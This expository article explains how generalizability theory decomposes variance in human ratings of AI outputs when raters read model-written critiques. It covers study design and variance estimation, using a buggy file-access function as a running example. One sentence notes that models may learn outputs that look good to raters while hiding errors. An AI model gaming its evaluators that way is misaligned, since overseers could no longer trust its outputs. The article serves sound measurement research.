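# Decomposing variance in critique-assisted judgments of model outputs

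## Human ratings, model-written critiques and generalizability theory

Generalizability theory is a statistical method for working out where the differences in a set of scores come from. When several people mark the same essays, some of the spread in their marks reflects real differences between the essays. The rest comes from marking conditions, such as who the marker was and what instructions they had. Specialists in educational testing developed the method in the 1960s. Researchers now apply it to people's scores of text and code produced by AI models. These raters increasingly read a critique by another model before they settle on a score.

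### Ratings, rubrics and critiques

Companies that build language models collect human ratings mainly to train them. An output here is one piece of text or code that a model produces and someone rates. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank several outputs for the same request, a separate reward model learns to predict those judgments, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce outputs with high predicted scores. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers mostly train on rankings and often keep ratings, such as a score from 1 to 5, as extra information. Such data can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so the number of raters per output is a practical question. Researchers also use human ratings for evaluation. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six people judged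 whether 180 model responses broke particular design rules, and the researchers used those labels to check three AI judges.

One short coding answer will serve as the example throughout. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, reprint a request for a Python function that opens a file, on condition that nobody can use it to reach files outside the directory /safedir. GPT-4's answer, in shortened form, runs like this:

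```
path = os.path.abspath(path)
if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError
return open(path, "r")
```

The function looks right but has a bug. The test in the second line compares characters, so it accepts any path that begins with "/safedir", including /safedir_private/keys.txt, which is in a different directory.

A rubric is the written criteria and scale that raters apply. For this answer it might ask for overall quality from 1 to 7, with 1 for code that nobody should use, 4 for code that works but has a serious flaw, and 7 for code that is correct and safe. An error taxonomy is a fixed list of error categories, often with severity levels, that raters use to mark individual faults. They might mark the path test as "security, major". Real schemes vary. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had raters label single sentences as accurate,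 inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or in no need of attribution. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), a study of AI-assisted social science, three expert reviewers applied a rubric with three dimensions, and the study sorted the failures into five types.

A critique is a text, or a set of marked errors, that a model (the critic) produces about one output. McAleese and colleagues trained a critic called CriticGPT at OpenAI, and it attached three substantive comments to the file function. The first describes the bug: a user could get round the test with a similarly named directory or with a symbolic link (a file that points to another location). The proposed fix, comparing whole directory names, is only partial because it doesn't address symbolic links. The second comment concerns the read-only mode, although the request never mentioned writing to files. The third concerns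 an error message that might expose sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues concede that CriticGPT overstated the severity of the last two issues, so a rater who reads the critique learns of a real flaw but also has to discount two inflated ones.

Raters get critiques because people miss too many errors without them. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) explains that nobody easily spots every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay, so models may learn to produce outputs that look good but contain errors people systematically overlook. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT caught far fewer deliberately planted bugs than the models did, even though the contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each answer. The contractors also wrote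 shorter reviews and sometimes did not know the libraries in question.

Assisted raters can rely on a critique even where it is wrong, and experiments with them have had mixed results. Some annotation pages are ordered to limit this influence. The page in *PrivacyAlign* (2026), for example, shows an AI-written comparison of two responses only after people have submitted their first labels, a preference and an explanation.

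### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. Validity is the extent to which scores support the interpretation people put on them, which here is the overall quality of the output. *Reliability*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong. Ratings of the file function could have the same problem. If ten raters overlook the faulty test and all give the function a 6, they agree perfectly, but the score is far too high. If they then read a critique that emphasizes the read-only mode and all lower their scores to 3, they still agree perfectly, and the score is closer to the truth, but for a bad reason.

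Reliability is still necessary. A rating that swings widely with the choice of rater is poor evidence about any output, however sensible the rubric.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated a data set to show that the usual checks can miss a bias that raters share. It contains 120 written requests by learners of English, with scores from three AI models and three human raters, and Kishore made the AI scores rise with length. The averaged AI scores correlated at .88 with the human average, against a usual benchmark of .70, and passed the other conventional tests of agreement. Yet for each standard deviation of extra length, they rose 0.23 points more than the human scores did. A bias common to all the AI raters produces no disagreement between them. Kishore adds that it even raises the reliability coefficient, because the analysis counts the effect of length as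 a real difference between the responses. Simulated data cannot show how common the problem is.

### What one agreement figure leaves out

Studies of AI outputs usually report agreement as a single number. The simplest is the percentage of cases in which two raters give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects that percentage for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

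A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two annotators of each response in *EUDAIMONIA* agreed in 86.7% of cases, with a kappa of 0.73, which implies that they would have agreed about half the time by chance. The three reviewers in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* reached an average pairwise kappa of 0.67. Both values are respectable, but neither can be used to identify the sources of the remaining disagreement.

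A small invented example makes the difficulty concrete. Four outputs get scores from rater 1, and then from either of two possible colleagues.

| Output | Rater 1 | A severe colleague | An erratic colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Neither colleague gives any output the same score as rater 1, and both differ from rater 1 by one point on average. But the severe colleague ranks the outputs in the same order as rater 1, so adding one point to each of that colleague's scores would remove the disagreement. The erratic colleague has swapped A with B and C with D, which can't be corrected by adding the same number to every score.

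Vague criteria could produce the erratic scores, for instance if the rubric leaves unclear whether an unsafe path test counts as a serious flaw. Differing critiques could also produce them, since the erratic colleague may have read critiques that identified the bugs in B and D but missed those in A and C. A vague rubric needs rewriting, whereas differing critiques call for a better critic or several critiques per output. The scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the study has to record who read which critique and vary the pairing.

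A shared critique may also reduce disagreement without improving anyone's judgment. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people rated a conference paper using the same AI-written critique. Their ratings were 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Eight ratings of one paper are weak evidence, and the narrower spread alone does not show whether the critique informed the four people or merely drew them towards one number.

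### The parts of a single score

Generalizability theory starts from one rater's score for one output and divides it into parts. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory: 1973–1980*, set out the simplest case for people who take several forms of a test, and it carries over directly to outputs and raters:

score = grand mean + output effect + rater effect + remainder

The grand mean is the average rating over all outputs and all raters. The output effect is an output's average over all raters minus the grand mean. The rater effect is a rater's average over all outputs minus the grand mean, so it measures how severe or lenient that rater is. The remainder is what is left of a rating after subtracting the other three terms.

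Suppose the grand mean is 4.5 on the seven-point scale. The file function would average 3.9 over all raters, an output effect of −0.6, and one particular rater averages 4.2 over all outputs, a rater effect of −0.3. The expected score is therefore 3.6. If the rater gives the function a 5, the remainder is +1.4. Perhaps the rater missed the faulty path test, read a critique that left it out, or was careless that afternoon. Separating a stable tendency of this rater to favour this output from passing noise requires the same rater to score the output more than once.

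The object of measurement is what the scores are meant to distinguish, which in this analysis is the model output. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) instead treats whole AI systems as the object, because a benchmark exists to compare systems. Error that matters little for one object can matter a great deal for another. A facet is a condition of measurement that can vary. The rater is a facet here, and the rubric and the critique can be facets too.

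The file function's long-run average of 3.9 is its universe score. Shavelson and Webb quote the definition from the theory's founding book: a person's universe score is the "mean score over all acceptable observations". The investigator decides which observations are acceptable. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module from 1992, describes an imaginary investigator who might accept only college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters of essays, while somebody else is interested in the judgments of high-school teachers. The same essay can have a different universe score for each of them. Security engineers and general programmers might likewise rate the file function quite differently. This is why the theory's founders wrote of universe scores and avoided the older term "true score". A universe score is an average of judgments under stated conditions, so it is a poor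 measure of quality if every acceptable rater overlooks the bug.

### From variance to coefficients

Output effects vary from one output to the next, rater effects vary from one rater to the next, and the remainder varies with every score. The variance of each is a variance component. Because the effects are uncorrelated, the components add up to the variance of a single score:

variance of scores = output variance + rater variance + remainder variance

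If the output variance is 0.50, the rater variance 0.10 and the remainder 0.60, all in squared scale points, the total is 1.20. Real differences between outputs make up 42% of the total, rater severity 8%, and the remainder 50%. The standard deviation is about 0.32 scale points for rater severity and about 0.77 for the remainder. A manager who responded to low agreement in these data by retraining the harshest raters would be addressing the smallest component.

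How much of this variance counts as error depends on how the scores are used. Absolute error is the difference between an output's observed score and its universe score. It matters when scores are compared with a fixed standard, such as releasing a model only if its outputs average at least 5, because a harsh panel could then fail a good model. Relative error is the error in an output's position relative to the other outputs. If every rater rates every output, severity lowers all the scores equally and does not change their order, so relative error contains only the remainder. McAleese and colleagues made use of this when they showed contractors four critiques of the same answer side by side, because human ratings are more consistent within a comparison than across separate ones. When different outputs go to different raters, a harsh rater lowers the scores of only some outputs, so severity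 becomes part of relative error as well.

Each kind of error has its own coefficient, and both run from 0 to 1:

generalizability coefficient = output variance / (output variance + relative error variance)

dependability coefficient = output variance / (output variance + absolute error variance)

With one rater, the generalizability coefficient in the example is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.60) = 0.455. The dependability coefficient also counts rater severity as error, which gives 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.10 + 0.60) = 0.417. Averaging over several raters divides the rater variance and the remainder by the number of raters, but does not change the output variance, which reflects real differences between outputs. Four raters reduce the remainder to 0.15 and the rater variance to 0.025. The generalizability coefficient then rises to 0.50 / 0.65 = 0.769, and the dependability coefficient to 0.50 / 0.675 = 0.741.

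| Raters per output | Relative error variance | Absolute error variance | Generalizability coefficient | Dependability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.455 | 0.417 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.350 | 0.625 | 0.588 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.175 | 0.769 | 0.741 |
| 8 | 0.075 | 0.088 | 0.870 | 0.851 |

Adding raters brings quickly diminishing returns. A generalizability coefficient of 0.90 would take eleven raters per output, which few projects could afford at the scale of a training set. Even with four raters, the average score is fairly rough. The standard deviation of its absolute error is about 0.42 points, so if the errors are roughly normal, about a third of outputs will have an average more than 0.42 points from their universe score.

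Generalizability theory involves two stages. A generalizability study (G-study) collects ratings and estimates the variance components. A decision study (D-study) then uses those components to predict the reliability of other designs, including untried ones. The table above is a small D-study.

With a second facet, an investigator can use a D-study to trade one kind of condition against another. Brennan's module gives an example in which people write essays on several topics and several raters mark each essay. The variance between writers is 0.25. The writers' rank order varies much more across topics (0.15) than across raters (0.04), and the residual is 0.12. Three topics and two raters give a generalizability coefficient of .74 and a dependability coefficient of .68. Adding raters beyond three raises the coefficients only slightly, while adding topics continues to help.

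The meaning of the coefficient also depends on the facets in the study. In Kishore's simulated data, repeated runs of one AI model with one wording of the instructions agreed almost perfectly, with a median of .93 on Krippendorff's alpha, another index that corrects for chance. When other models and wordings were counted as equally acceptable, the generalizability coefficient of a single run was .74. Five runs of the same configuration raised it only to .78, whereas four runs spread over two models and two wordings raised it to .88. When only one model and one wording were used, both were hidden facets, conditions that stay constant in a study so that their effects look like properties of what is being measured. If everyone in a study reads the same critique of an output, the critique is also a hidden facet, and the study cannot detect critique variance, the part of an output's score that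 depends on which critique its raters read.

An older psychiatric study, which Shavelson and Webb use as an illustration, closely resembles critique-assisted rating. Two interviewers each spoke to 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters then scored the survivors' anxiety from the interviews. The variance between survivors was 1.84. Raters differed little in how they ordered the survivors (0.27), but the order depended heavily on which interviewer had supplied the material (1.82). The generalizability coefficient was 0.33 with one interviewer and one rater, and 0.56 with two of each. Training the raters to agree would not have reduced the largest identified source of error. Raters of code can look at the code as well as the critique, so a critique should matter less than an interview did in this study, and two interviewers are too few for a precise estimate. Still, the study shows that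 the material given to a rater can be a larger source of error than the rater.

### Origins of the method

Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced generalizability theory in a 1963 article subtitled "a liberalization of reliability theory". Classical test theory had divided a score into a true score and a single error term, and the new theory used techniques from the analysis of variance to divide the error as well. In 1972 the three and Harinder Nanda published their 1960s research as a book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, write that most researchers date the theory from that book, but that its beginnings may go back to the 1920s. Recent work on AI ratings still relies on Brennan's 2001 book, *Generalizability Theory*, for the formulas. Bayerl and Paul (2007), in *Identifying Sources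 of Disagreement*, applied the method to text annotation, the labelling of language data by hand. They treated kappa as a first approximation of how much disagreement there is, and generalizability theory as a way to find out why.

Their demonstration used published data on phonetic transcription, in which four teams had transcribed consonants in a broad notation and in a narrow, more detailed one. Differences between the teams explained only 0.41% of the variance in agreement, while the level of detail explained 34% and the particular consonant 26%. Agreement averaged 89% in the broad notation and 64% in the narrow one. The 34% figure is imprecise because it rests on a comparison of just two levels of detail. The data were also percentages of agreement rather than scores, so the analysis shows where agreement was low but doesn't give a universe score for anything.

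Applications to AI have multiplied since 2025, often with AI models as raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compared two human raters with seven AI raters on essays by 30 writers. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that one or two factors usually accounted for most of the variance in automated ratings. The choice of AI judge was most often the main factor, and variation between repeated runs of the same judge mattered much less. Messing recommends running a small pilot in which conditions vary as they will in actual use, and using it to estimate the variance components before paying for the full study.

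## Designing the rating study

Even a small pilot needs a design, which is a plan of who rates which outputs, with which rubric and after reading which critique. If two conditions always change together, no later analysis can tell their effects apart. An investigator therefore has to make several choices before collecting ratings.

### Outputs or models

The object of measurement depends on how the scores will be used. It is the output when someone is picking good outputs for a training set, and the model when someone is choosing between models. The textbook chapter *Reliability* works through the second case. There, the prompts become a facet, because any set of prompts is only a sample of what users might ask. Brennan notes a parallel in education, where evaluators sometimes compare whole classes and the pupils become one of the conditions of measurement.

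Suppose six models each answer the same ten prompts, which gives 60 outputs. The output variance of 0.50 in the earlier example might consist of 0.08 between models, 0.22 between prompts and 0.20 from the model-prompt interaction. The interaction is large if one model writes a safe file function but a poor sorting function, while another does the reverse. It also includes chance variation, since a model might answer the same prompt differently on another day. Prompt difficulty doesn't affect the ranking of the models, because they all answer the same prompts, but the interaction does. With one prompt and perfect ratings, the generalizability coefficient for models would be 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.20) = 0.29, so adding raters could not raise it above that. Using ten prompts reduces the interaction variance to 0.02 and raises the coefficient to 0.80.

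A study can therefore have a high coefficient for outputs and a low one for models, and reporting the first as evidence about the second is a mistake. An investigator can detect this mistake by splitting the prompts in half and finding that the two halves rank the models differently, even though the raters agree closely on each output. In the rest of this section, outputs are the object of measurement.

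### Random and fixed conditions

A facet is random if the investigator would have been equally willing to use many other levels in place of the ones in the study, and fixed if the study includes every level of interest.

| Condition | Usual treatment | Claim that the scores can support |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Random | Other qualified raters would score the outputs similarly |
| Rubric | Fixed | The results hold for the rubrics in the study |
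| Error category | Fixed | The results hold for this taxonomy |
| Critic | Fixed | The results hold for these critics, in these versions |
| Critique | Random | Other critiques by the same critic would lead to similar scores |
| Assistance | Fixed | Ratings with and without critiques differ by a certain amount |

Treating a facet as fixed rather than random changes the coefficient even when the ratings stay the same. In Brennan's essay example, the coefficient of .74 for three topics and two raters treats the topics as random, so the interaction of writer and topic, 0.05 after averaging, counts as error. If an investigator intends to use the same three topics every time, the 0.05 counts as universe-score variance instead, and the coefficient rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.04) = .88. The data are no better, and the higher coefficient doesn't apply to how the writers would do on other topics. Kishore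 found a similar rise in the simulated ratings, from .93 to .98, when treating three AI models as a fixed panel.

A reader can't tell from the ratings whether a claim extends beyond the study's fixed conditions, and has to compare the claim with the list of those conditions. At least one facet must be random, because if every condition is fixed, there is nothing to generalize over and the error is zero by definition.

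Critics are the hardest to classify as fixed or random. Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* treats AI judges as fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately and don't want to generalize to a population of models. Brennan's *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects* (2017) gives a reason for sometimes treating essay-scoring programs as random. The owner of one program may care only about that program, but a user may reasonably worry about how any single program would perform. A developer with one critic is like the owner. Claims about critics in general would require many critics, because a variance estimated from only a few is very imprecise. With three AI models, Kishore estimated the variance in severity between models at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. It is therefore better to treat two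 critics as fixed and compare them directly.

Rubrics can be treated as random only if they are different wordings of the same criteria. Kishore points out that a rewording that adds a criterion is a different instrument. An error taxonomy is a complete list, so its categories are fixed. A rater who marks five categories on one form has given one rating, and counting it as five makes the study look five times as large as it is. In such data, marks from the same form resemble one another much more than two raters' marks for the same category do.

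Assistance is a fixed facet because its two conditions, with and without a critique, are the only ones of interest. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* similarly treats the type of rater, human or AI, as fixed, and individual raters and writing tasks as random. To measure the effect of assistance, the investigator estimates the average score and each variance component separately for assisted and unassisted ratings, then compares them. Pooling the ratings hides these differences. If critiques lower scores by 0.8 points on average and half of the ratings are assisted, pooling adds 0.8² / 4 = 0.16 to the variance. The investigator may mistake that for disagreement between raters, although the residuals will be mostly positive for unassisted ratings and mostly negative for assisted ones.

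### Crossed and nested facets

Raters and outputs are crossed if every rater scores every output. One facet is nested in another if each of its levels occurs with only one level of the other. Critiques are nested in outputs because a critic writes each critique for one output. CriticGPT's comments on the file function, for example, would make no sense next to other code. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education, gives a close parallel in which a team of raters (r) scored teachers (p) on tasks (t) that were unique to each teacher. In the slides, this design is written as (t:p) × r, where the colon means "nested in" and the cross means "crossed with". The equivalent for assisted ratings is (critique:output) × rater.

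Nesting merges components. If every critique could accompany every output, an analysis could estimate the average effect of each critique and, separately, its interaction with particular outputs. With nested critiques it can estimate only the sum:

variance of critiques within outputs = critique variance + critique-by-output variance

Pairing each critique only with the output it describes loses little information, because a critique has no meaningful effect on other outputs. Hiring new raters for every output does more harm. The investigator then can't separate differences in the raters' severity from their differing opinions of particular outputs, and so can't tell whether training raters to use the scale would help.

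Brennan's module recommends a crossed G-study partly because it estimates variance components that a nested design combines. If each topic in the essay example has its own raters, the interaction of writer and rater (0.04) and the residual (0.12) merge into 0.16. Researchers can add the separate figures to predict how the nested design would perform, but they can't recover those figures from the sum.

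Components also merge when a facet has only one level, which Brennan calls "the problem of one". Suppose everybody in the essay example writes on a single topic and two raters mark each essay. The topic suits some writers better than others, and both raters give those writers higher marks. The interaction of writer and topic, 0.15, therefore looks like a real difference between writers. The study can detect only the remaining error, which is (0.04 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.08.

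apparent coefficient = (0.25 + 0.15) / (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.08) = 0.83

coefficient for writing on any topic = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.08) = 0.52

Brennan's remedy for this bias is an additional study, which may be smaller, in which the same people write on at least two topics. A larger sample does not remove the bias, and neither does a series of studies that each use a different single topic, because every study in the series has the same fault.

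For assisted ratings, the arrangement of critiques and raters determines what merges:

| Assisted ratings of each output | Components that merge | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|---|
| One critique, several raters | Critique variance and output variance | Assisted raters seem to agree unusually well, and output variance is larger than in unassisted ratings |
| Several critiques, one rater for each | Critique variance and the remainder | The remainder is larger than in unassisted ratings, for no identifiable reason |
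| One critic throughout | The critic's consistent errors about an output and output variance | Nothing looks wrong until another critic's critiques produce a different ranking |
| One rating of an output per rater | The rater's lasting opinion of the output, the response to that critique, and passing noise | All three appear as one remainder |

A large number of ratings is not enough to separate the highest-order interaction from error. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions (2026)* analysed 14,400 automated scores of essays by 300 people, but there was only one score for each combination of person, task and the two parts of the scoring system, so the interaction of all four could not be separated from error.

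Sometimes the data separate two components only partly, which is harder to notice. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), AI models scored answers to several clinical questions. On one question, prompt order and repeated runs each seemed to account for about 22% of the variance. No other question had substantial variance from both, and the study concluded that the data had not separated them cleanly.

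### A complete design

In a fully crossed design, 24 raters would score 60 outputs under two rubrics, first without a critique and then with each of two critiques. That would take 8,640 ratings, and every rater would score each output six times. The following design needs only 960 ratings, and no rater scores the same output twice.

| | Rubric 1 | Rubric 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of one output without a critique | 4 | 4 | 8 |
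| Ratings of it with critique A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ratings of it with critique B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All ratings of one output | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| All ratings of 60 outputs | 480 | 480 | 960 |
| Raters | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Ratings per rater | 40 | 40 | 40 |

One critic writes two critiques of each output, in separate runs and without seeing either rubric. Each output needs at least two critiques because with only one, the critique would be a hidden facet. The same two critiques are used with both rubrics, so different critiques can't explain a difference between the rubrics. Four people read each of the 120 critiques.

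Each rater uses only one rubric, because someone who has spent hours marking errors by category may keep looking for those categories when giving a single overall score. But one group of 12 raters may happen to be harsher than the other. If the rater variance is 0.10, the difference in average severity between the groups has a standard deviation of √(0.10/12 + 0.10/12) = 0.13 points, so the study could detect a gap of half a point between the rubrics but not a tenth of a point.

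The design covers only one critic. A second critic, with two critiques per output and again two readers for each critique under each rubric, would add eight ratings per output and bring the total to 1,440. Each rater would then score each of the 60 outputs exactly once. Either version would take considerable time. If each rating took fifty minutes, as it did for the contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study of code, the 960 ratings in the one-critic design would take 800 hours, or about 33 hours per rater.

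Leaving out most of the 8,640 combinations may reduce precision only slightly. Messing projected the standard error of a safety benchmark under different designs. Using three AI judges and three wordings of the instructions, instead of one of each, lowered the projected error by 49% at nine times the cost. Crossing everything, with eight repeats, lowered it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. The pattern may differ for human raters, so it should be tested in a pilot.

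### Random assignment

A random draw should decide which rubric each rater uses, which outputs they score, and which of these come with critique A or B. The panels of raters for different outputs should overlap, so that a chain of comparisons connects all the raters. For example, the file function might share two of its raters with one output and three others with another. If fixed teams each scored their own batch instead, and one team's average was half a point lower, there would be no way to tell whether the team was harsher or its outputs were worse, because no rater would have scored outputs from both batches.

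Raters should also not choose when to open a critique. They would probably open one when an output confused them, so the assisted ratings would come mainly from difficult outputs. Some outputs would then have fewer assisted ratings than others, which is easy to spot in the 960-rating design because every output should have eight ratings of each kind.

### Carry-over and order

If the same people give assisted and unassisted ratings, the critiques may still influence their later unassisted ratings. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with a simulated medical task. In their third experiment, 197 people judged whether images of invented tissue contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI gave correct advice about most of the images but was always wrong about those with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells. Half of the participants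 had the advice first and then worked alone, and the other half did the reverse. Their error rates on the images where the AI was wrong were as follows:

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, then with advice | 7% | 37% |
| With advice, then alone | 37% | 33% |

People who had seen the advice kept making the AI's mistake when they later worked without it. Researchers often handle order effects by assigning half of the participants to each order and averaging the results, but here averaging understates the advice's effect. In the first phase, before any carry-over is possible, the advice raises the error rate by 30 percentage points. Averaged over both phases, the error rate is 37% with advice and 20% without it, so the effect appears to be only 17 points.

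Giving raters new outputs for their unassisted work would not fully protect them either. In the same experiment, participants working alone also judged five new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells. Those who had started with the advice followed the AI's bias on an average of 3.72 of the five, compared with 2.65 for the others. Warning raters about AI error helps but is not enough. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, told some participants beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. When working alone afterwards, these participants made the AI's error on 13% to 14% of the critical images, compared with 24% to 31% for people who were not warned. The task had clear right answers and an AI with one consistent fault, so the size of the effect may differ for critiques of code, but it is large enough that assisted work should never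 come before unassisted work.

In the simplest version of the 960-rating design, each rater scores 20 outputs without critiques and then 20 others with them. All the assisted ratings come later, when raters are more practised or more tired. To measure the effect of practice or fatigue, the investigator could have three raters under each rubric work without critiques throughout, three work with critiques throughout, and six switch halfway. The number of ratings of each kind stays the same. If practice or fatigue matters, the average score will drift between the first and second halves even among the raters who never see a critique. With six such raters, the study would detect only a fairly large drift.

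Another option is to have 12 raters see critiques throughout the study and the other 12 never see them. This rules out carry-over, but the comparison includes any chance difference in severity between the groups, and it can't be used to measure how an individual rater responds to critiques.

Each rater should also see the outputs in a different random order. If everyone reads the file function right after an excellent answer, the contrast may lower its score, and this will look like a property of the function. It also helps to record each rating's position in the session, because an average over the whole session hides any trend. In Vicente and Matute's second and third experiments, errors on the critical images became more frequent as the assisted phase went on, perhaps because people checked the advice less carefully.

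### Blinding and repeat ratings

Raters should not know which model wrote an output, since a model's reputation could raise or lower the score. The investigator can remove names and stock phrases, then ask raters at the end to guess which model wrote each output. With six models, raters who can't tell them apart should guess right about one time in six. A much higher rate means that raters recognized models by their style, though it doesn't prove that this affected the scores. To test that more directly, the investigator can show the model names to some raters, chosen at random, and compare their scores with the other raters' scores for the same outputs.

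Raters can't be blinded to whether they have a critique, but they should all read the same description of the critic. Participants in Vicente and Matute's second experiment relied less on the AI after reading one additional sentence about its fallibility. If instructions differ between groups, an apparent effect of the critiques may come from the instructions. Identical instructions are still a hidden facet, so the report of the study should quote them.

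Repeat ratings, which separate a rater's lasting opinion of an output from passing noise, should be collected before raters see any critique, because a critic may influence their standards. If everyone begins without critiques, each of the 24 raters could score five outputs again a week after first rating them. These 120 extra ratings should be kept separate from the main 960. Raters can look more consistent than they are because they remember their earlier scores. This is probably happening if scores match almost perfectly after a day but much less well after two weeks.

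### Testing the design on simulated ratings

Before paying any raters, the investigator can generate artificial ratings with the planned layout and analyse them. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), a study of how much measured AI preferences depend on the measuring instrument, used synthetic data in which the instrument had no effect. Running the usual analysis on such data shows how large an effect chance alone can produce.

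The same check works for critique variance. In the 960-rating design, if the remainder is 0.60 and the critiques make no difference, the standard error of the estimated critique variance is about 0.03, so estimates between −0.06 and 0.06 could easily arise by chance. The design could reliably detect a true critique variance of 0.15, but not one of 0.03. A true variance cannot be negative, so analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* reports each case in which this happens, because a negative estimate shows only that the design could not separate the facet from noise.

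## Estimating the variance components

If every rater has scored every output, an investigator can estimate the variance components by analysis of variance, which uses averages and subtraction. Most rating studies are missing some of these scores and need software, but the software estimates the same quantities, and doing the calculation by hand shows what they mean.

### Analysis of variance by hand

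Suppose five raters score the same 20 outputs on the seven-point scale. The 20 output averages have a variance of 0.62, which includes both real differences between outputs and a fifth of the remainder variance, because each average covers five ratings. The five rater averages have a variance of 0.13, which includes a twentieth of the remainder variance, because each rater's average covers 20 ratings.

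To estimate the remainder variance, the investigator calculates a leftover for each rating:

leftover = rating − output's average − rater's average + grand mean

The squares of the 100 leftovers add up to 45.6, and dividing by the 76 degrees of freedom gives 0.60. The leftovers sum to zero for every output and every rater, so only 19 × 4 = 76 of them can vary freely.

Analysts usually multiply the variance of the averages by the number of ratings in each average to get mean squares, which here are 5 × 0.62 = 3.10 for outputs and 20 × 0.13 = 2.60 for raters. An expected mean square is the average of a mean square over many repetitions of the study with new outputs and raters.

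| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected mean square | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 19 | 3.10 | remainder variance + 5 × output variance | (3.10 − 0.60) / 5 = 0.50 |
| Raters | 4 | 2.60 | remainder variance + 20 × rater variance | (2.60 − 0.60) / 20 = 0.10 |
| Remainder | 76 | 0.60 | remainder variance | 0.60 |

The investigator sets each mean square equal to its expected value and solves for the components, which are those of the earlier example.

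Designs with more facets have more lines in the table, but the procedure is the same. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) crossed people with four conditions of measurement, including the AI model and the format, which produced 31 mean squares. The analysis estimated the highest-order interaction first and then the simpler effects, because the expected mean square of a simpler effect contains the variance components of the interactions that include it.

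### Negative estimates

If the rater mean square had been 0.40, the estimated rater variance would be (0.40 − 0.60) / 20 = −0.01. Correct arithmetic can give a negative estimate like this when the five rater averages happen to be closer together than noise alone would usually make them. The true rater variance would then probably be near zero.

Replacing such an estimate with zero too early changes other components. Suppose four raters score every output under each of two wordings of the rubric, with these mean squares:

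| Source | Mean square |
|---|---|
| Outputs | 3.00 |
| Output by rater | 0.40 |
| Output by wording | 1.00 |
| Remainder | 0.60 |

The output-by-rater variance is (0.40 − 0.60) / 2 = −0.10. Keeping this value when solving for the output variance gives (3.00 − 0.40 − 1.00 + 0.60) / 8 = 0.275, while setting it to zero first gives (3.00 − 1.00) / 8 = 0.25. The depression study solved for all the components before setting negative values to zero.

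Replacing negative estimates with zero also biases averages across studies upward. If the true critique variance is zero and each study's standard error is 0.03, about half of the estimates will be negative. The original estimates will average close to zero, but replacing the negative ones with zero raises the average to about 0.012. A reviewer could mistake this for a small but real effect of the critiques, so studies should publish the original estimates as well.

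### Facets with few levels

An estimate of rater variance from five raters is very uncertain, no matter how many outputs they score. The table below shows 95% intervals for an estimated rater variance of 0.10, assuming that every rater scores the same 20 outputs and that rater effects are roughly normal.

| Raters | 95% interval for the rater variance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 132 |
| 3 | 0.005 to 5.1 |
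| 5 | 0.02 to 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.03 to 0.40 |
| 24 | 0.05 to 0.23 |

On a seven-point scale, the largest possible variance is 9, which occurs when half the ratings are 1 and half are 7. The interval for two raters therefore excludes no possible value. Rating more outputs does not solve this problem. Huebner, Skar and Huang, in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, analysed 6,704 ratings of 419 school texts on eight scales, but the same two people gave all the ratings, so any estimate of how much raters differ in severity is based on the difference between those two.

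Interactions with outputs are easier to estimate because they draw on many combinations. In Kishore's simulated data, the variance in severity between four wordings of the instructions was 0.053, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996. The variance of the interaction between responses and models was 0.154, with an interval from 0.126 to 0.191. There were only three models, but each pair of them provided 120 comparisons, one for each response. Similarly, a study needs only two critiques per output to estimate critique variance reasonably well, because sixty outputs then provide sixty pairs of critiques to compare. Two critics give much less information about the variance between critics because they form only one pair.

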